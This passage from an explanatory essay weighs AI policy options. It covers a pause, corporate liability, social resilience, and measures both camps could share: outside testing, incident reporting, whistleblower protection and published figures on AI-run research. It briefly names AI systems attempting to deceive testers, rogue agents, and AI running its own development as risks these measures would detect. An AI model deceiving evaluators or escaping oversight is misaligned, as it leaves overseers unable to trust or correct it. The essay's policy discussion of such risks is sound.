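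The calculation also treats all deaths alike. Extinction would take several decades of life from the average person, while a cure for a disease of old age might add ten years. Counting years of life instead of lives would therefore favour the pause, unless AI could extend lives by much more than ten years. The case for a pause would be overwhelming if future generations were counted too, since extinction would prevent them all from existing.

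### What the sceptics would do instead

Many sceptics would rather hold companies liable under existing laws for the harm they do. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that new AI laws should not weaken this liability, and Amodei adds that obeying an AI law should not protect a careless company from being sued. But both think liability alone is not enough.

Liability is a limited deterrent because a company can't lose more than it has. Suppose a company worth $2 trillion takes a 1 in 1,000 risk of doing $100 trillion of damage. On average, the risk costs the world $100 billion but the company's owners only $2 billion, because they don't have to pay the rest if the company goes bankrupt. Liability would then give them a fiftieth of the incentive they should have to avoid the risk.

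Rules on present uses of AI would help the people it already harms, and some would also make a disaster less likely. A rule about face recognition would not affect how OpenAI trains its next model, but a rule that keeps AI away from weapons would make it harder for a misaligned system to do great damage. Even rivals can agree on such a rule, as Joe Biden and Xi Jinping did in November 2024 when they agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

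Kapoor and colleagues favour social resilience, which doesn't require anyone to predict what AI will do. A hospital that can treat patients when its computers fail is better prepared for criminals, faulty updates and rogue agents. Countries can also improve their own defences without a treaty. But repairing old software and training staff takes years, so resilience is easier to achieve if AI improves slowly. People who doubt that resilience would be enough against a superintelligence can still support it, as Hendrycks does when he asks companies to use a pause to make repairs.

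### Measures that serve both sides

Someone worried about discrimination and someone worried about extinction both need to know what AI systems do, and neither can rely on the companies to tell them. Several measures would help both:

| Measure | How it helps with present harms | How it helps with extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Outside testing | Finds biased or unreliable systems before people depend on them | Finds dangerous skills and attempts to deceive |
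| Incident reporting | Lets hospitals, police forces and others learn from one another's failures | Warns of misaligned behaviour while AI is still too weak to do lasting harm |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Exposes companies that hide faults in products | Exposes companies that ignore their own safety staff |
| Public figures on how companies use AI and computing power | Show how much of their effort goes into safety and serving customers | Show whether AI has started to run its own development |

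Anthropic has begun to publish figures of the last kind. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its computing power. Such figures would be more useful if every company had to publish them and outsiders checked them.

The sides agree more about testing than about what should follow a bad result. In June Amodei proposed letting the government block or reverse the release of a model that failed testing, as it can with unsafe cars, aircraft and drugs (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Sacks opposes that kind of government approval. A law could first require companies to let outsiders test their models and publish the results, and leave the power to block releases for a later vote.

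Incident reporting is less controversial, and aviation shows how it can work. Nick Reese, a former technology official at the Department of Homeland Security, told ABC News that people "don't tolerate commercial airline crashes" but do tolerate serious AI failures. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA in confidence, so that airlines can learn from them. AI companies have had near misses too, and one of Anthropic's went unnoticed for seven months. If companies had to search their records for such incidents and share what they found, a rival could fix the same fault before it caused harm.

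These measures would not slow AI down much, so people who put the risk at 10% will consider them inadequate. But the measures would make a later pause more practical, because a government can't tell whether companies have stopped unless it knows what they are training.
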